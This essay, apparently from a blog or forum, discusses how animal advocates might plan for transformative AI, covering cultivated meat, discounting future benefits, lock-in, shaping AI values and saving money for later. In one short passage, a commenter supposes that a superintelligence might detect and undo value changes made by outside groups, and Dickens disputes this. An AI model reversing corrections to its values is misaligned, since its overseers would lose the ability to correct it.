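A commenter called titotal objected that Dickens's post assumes superintelligence will soon build every technology anyone has proposed. Someone in 1965 might have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket but no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. Practical obstacles are hard to foresee, so a list of imagined inventions doesn't reliably predict what will be built. Chris Leong accepted that the future will be very strange, but pointed out that Dickens also has to show that this changes what advocates should do.

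Another commenter, Hodz, described a middle course in which AI might replace programmers but not investigative journalists, laboratory workers or carers. Dickens called this conceivable but very unlikely, because programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI development. The cultivated-meat post's author suggested that society might insist on human decision-makers for longer than Dickens expects, even when machines could do better.

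Dickens agreed that AGI may not come soon and that planning for a world without it has value. He also called it reasonable to leave AI out of one's plans because it is too unpredictable. He objected only to people who confidently predict that AI will solve the science of cultivated meat but leave regulation unchanged, a narrower criticism than his post suggested. If AGI is too unpredictable to forecast, he wrote, nobody should predict which technical problems it will solve. But this also counts against his own claim that self-copying machines would make cultivated meat trivially easy.

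### Would anyone still want farmed meat?

Hazo, another commenter, asked why people who survived AGI would stop wanting meat from animals. Many people want their food to be as natural as possible and find cultivated meat disgusting. AI might persuade them to give up this preference or help them satisfy it.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* develops the same argument. AI that makes cultivated meat cheap would probably make farming cheaper too, through automation and better breeding. If a year's supply of either kind of meat cost about $10, a rich consumer would not care about a difference of 25 cents and would choose by taste. The author gives an 80% chance that cultivated meat succeeds technically after transformative AI, and a 40% chance that it (or another method without living animals) then supplies most meat, for a 32% chance overall that factory farms become obsolete.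 The author also hopes that greater wealth could make farms more humane, because decent treatment would take a smaller share of people's income.

That 32% is based on the assumption that humans as we know them still exist. One commenter replied that most people in AI safety are resigned to biological humans disappearing after transformative AI, then accepted the correction that in good futures some humans would remain, much as the Amish do today, but would not be a major force. Another commenter pointed out that a company mining Venus would send robots, which do not eat meat.

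People who disagree about farming may therefore be disagreeing about human survival. In 2025 the grantmaker Lewis Bollard described six possible outcomes by 2050 and asked whether McDonald's promise to use cage-free eggs would still matter in each. Dickens replied with rough probabilities.

| Outcome by 2050 | Would the pledge matter, according to Bollard? | Dickens's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans remain | No | 65% |
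| Humans remain but eat very different food | No | 15% |
| Radical change, and people no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Probably | Low |
| AGI matters about as much as the internet | Yes | Almost zero |
| No AGI | Yes | 15% |

The 65% is a 50% chance that everyone dies plus a 15% chance of mind uploads or something similar. These figures leave about a 20% chance that AGI arrives and physical humans survive it. If factory farming then had a 68% chance of continuing, as the essay on farms implies, the chance of factory farming after AGI would be about 14%. This combines two people's guesses, but it suggests that even someone who shares Dickens's view of human survival need not dismiss the middle course.

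### Counting only what arrives in time

Bollard was commenting on *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, 2025), which Dickens partly relies on. Vaintrob and West divide the future into a fairly normal period and a transformed one, and they expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035. They would value an achievement's effects after the change at almost zero unless advocates have a specific reason to think the achievement will survive.

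Bollard thought this went too far, since the last three outcomes in his table did not seem much less likely than the first three. West replied that companies already use a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges, and that robot managers in a transformed economy would have a better excuse. He argued that advocates should not assume the pledges will last, though he did not claim they would certainly fail.

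Vaintrob and West suggest discounting a benefit by about 10% for each year before it arrives. A benefit ten years away then counts for 35% of its value, and one twenty years away for 12%. In one charity's calculation, a similar adjustment cut the median time that corporate pledges stay relevant from 37 years to nine. Vasco Grilo, who expects AI to take longer, prefers 3% a year, which leaves a benefit twenty years away with 54% of its value. The choice of rate can determine which project looks best, as it can with Tarsney's fading effects.

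The review took two or three days, and its authors call their conclusions tentative. They found few projects ready for large grants and did not recommend radical changes to animal welfare work. In planning for the period after transformative AI, they would focus more on wild animals than on farmed ones. They expect some new technology to outcompete farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen, but think people might keep wild animals out of affection for nature.

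The arguments on both sides suggest four ways to plan for upheaval. For example, a group with $1 million that wants to overturn a state ban on cultivated meat could spend the money on that campaign, look for quicker gains elsewhere, try to influence the upheaval itself, or wait.

### Acting where change is slow

James Özden told Dickens that advocates may have the most influence in the futures most like the present. He doubts that today's campaigns could predictably help animals if people upload their minds or AI companies replace governments. Advocates might therefore do best to plan for an ordinary future, even if they think it unlikely.

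The value of money aimed at a particular future depends on the chance of that future multiplied by the difference the money would make there. On Dickens's figures, a future without AGI has a 15% chance and all the others together have 85%. To be worth as much, a dollar aimed at the future without AGI would have to do about 5.7 times as much good in that future as a dollar aimed at the others would do in theirs. That could be true if nobody knows how to influence a transformed world. The commenter zdgroff gave more than even odds that AGI's impact will either take over ten years to arrive or not be so radical. On those odds, a dollar aimed at the ordinary future would not have to do more good than one aimed at a transformed future.

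The campaign against the ban does fairly well by this test. Without AGI, courts, legislatures and farm lobbies would work as they do now, and repealing the ban could matter for decades. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* looks only about five years ahead and assumes no AGI in that time. It finds that AI could help with many scientific problems but probably not with bans, and advises funders who believe in cultivated meat to prevent more bans. But cultivated meat might stay expensive without AGI, in which case repeal would change little.

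Some things may also change slowly even if most others change fast. Michael St Jules argued in reply to Dickens that culture shifts mainly because older generations die and younger ones grow up with different values. After ten years of rapid technological progress, most of the same people would still be alive, with most of the same tastes. If AI greatly extended their lives, those tastes could last much longer. Religious rules may be similarly durable. According to the post on clean meat, up to 2 billion people could reject cultivated meat if it were not halal. In 2025 a leading authority on Islamic law approved it under certain conditions, which current production methods do not meet. Work on halal production could therefore stay useful after a state legislature had lost its importance.

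### Taking gains before the change

If a transformation would undo most of their achievements, advocates can choose projects that help animals before it happens. Grilo gives the example of a charity that supplies machines for stunning shrimp before slaughter. He estimates that a machine starts working about 1.6 years after a donation, and he had assumed it would provide ten years of benefit. Counting only the first ten years after the donation would leave 84% of that benefit, and counting only the first five would leave 34%.

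The campaign against the ban looks much worse by this standard. Suppose the group wins in two years, but cultivated meat takes another eight to become cheap enough for many people to buy. The benefit would start ten years from now and count for 35% of its value at Vaintrob and West's rate. By their simplest rule, which ignores anything more than ten years away, the campaign would be worth nothing. It would look better if a product were ready and only the law prevented its sale.

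Dickens's criticism of AI training for charity staff is weaker here. He says the training has an "expiration date" because AI keeps getting easier to use and will eventually replace the staff. But a course that makes a campaign more effective for three years can be worth its price even if it is useless after that. Vaintrob and West consider this kind of training promising for the same reason. Quick gains have little effect on how animals live after the change, though, and advocates who expect vast numbers of animals in the far future may care most about how those animals live.

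### Influencing the transition itself

Advocates could instead try to affect the features of society that the transition might fix in place. Vaintrob and West are most interested in preventing harmful lock-ins. Under current law, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, so farmers can earn money from animals that nobody wants to eat. If AI systems enforced such a law indefinitely, animal farming could continue after it had lost its purpose. West compares this to American ports that have to pay dockworkers whose jobs machines have taken over.

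For the group with $1 million, winning shelf space in one state next year would then matter less than keeping a ban out of a national constitution or a treaty that AI might later enforce. A ban with an expiry date might be an acceptable compromise, because later governments would have to decide again. Vaintrob and West also warn against locking in well-meant rules. For example, a declaration on the rights of nature forbids modifying living beings in ways that threaten their genetic integrity. West fears that such a rule would prevent people from engineering farmed animals to feel less pain.

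Other advocates want to shape the values of AI systems. Dickens thinks it could be worth paying to raise the chance that aligned AI would care about animals, even from 90% to 91%. Özden worried that a superintelligence might notice that pressure groups had altered its values and undo the change. Dickens replied that an AI would judge any change by its current values, so it would have no reason to restore the old ones.

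Vaintrob and West raise the more practical doubt that developers may train future systems by methods unrelated to today's, and that competition may shape the treatment of animals more than any system's values do, just as competition can put a kind farmer out of business today. They prefer general values to specific rules about, say, hens. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* recommends building relationships with AI companies, which would be useful even if AGI took decades.

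Dickens thinks advocates may do the most good by campaigning for a pause in AI development, though he is not very confident of this. A pause would give them time to learn what would help animals, and they don't need to know that already to campaign for one.

### Saving for people who know more

The group could also invest its $1 million and leave the decision to people who will know more. The economist Philip Trammell argued for this approach in general before his work with Patel on capital after automation. Most people prefer to benefit sooner, and investors earn a return partly for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can collect that return and help more people later. In 2021 the charity Founders Pledge set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund to invest donations and spend them over decades or centuries.

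At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million invested today would grow to about $11 quadrillion by 2500, roughly 100 times what the world now produces in a year. No fund could keep growing at that rate unless the whole economy did too. A government might also seize the money, or later trustees might spend it on aims the donors would have rejected. If the chance of losing everything in one of these ways were 2% a year, the fund would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of surviving until 2500. Its expected value would still be about $770 billion, all of it from the unlikely case in which the fund survives.

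AI adds the danger that money could become useless. There might be no humans left to spend it, no farms to reform, or nobody willing to honour a human's claim to property. Dickens rejects the idea that property rights would survive AGI, citing Kulveit's essay in support. If Trammell and Patel are right that capital could earn nearly all income after full automation, savings might instead become more powerful than ever, and a patient fund for animals could greatly influence how people and machines treat animals.

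Short timelines also shorten the wait before giving. Trammell's original case for waiting depends on decades or centuries of compound growth, but someone who expects AGI within ten years would save mainly to learn what happens. In a comment on the Vaintrob and West review, OscarD argued that donors to animal causes who expect AGI that soon should probably invest now and give later, because they would spend the money better after seeing how things turned out. He also expects future values to reflect the wealth and power of people alive today, which would make it useful to have wealthy people who care about animals.

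*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* suggests that if cultivated meat became competitive, each dollar spent on ending factory farming might do two to five times as much good as it does today. Suppose a group invests its money for ten years at 5% a year, so that it grows by 63%. Suppose also that, if money can still help by then, there is a 20% chance that each dollar does three times as much good as now and an 80% chance that it does the same amount. Each dollar saved would then do as much good, on average, as 1.63 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or $2.28, spent today.

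Waiting is still worse if there is more than a 56% chance that money has become useless by then, or about 8% a year. At 5% a year the group should wait, and at 10% it should spend now on something that produces results quickly. The case for waiting is strongest if AI transforms cultivated meat but leaves money, donors and farms in place, a middle course that Dickens considers implausible.

Even the author who wants the movement to invest favours building skills and organisations, with some spending on animals now, over simply leaving money in the bank. New donors will probably enter the field soon, which makes savings less valuable, but they could not quickly replace experienced campaigners or good relationships with policymakers. The group might keep a small team working on the ban and train its staff for a larger campaign later. If AGI soon did the campaigning better, that training would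 lose its value even if the group's savings did not.
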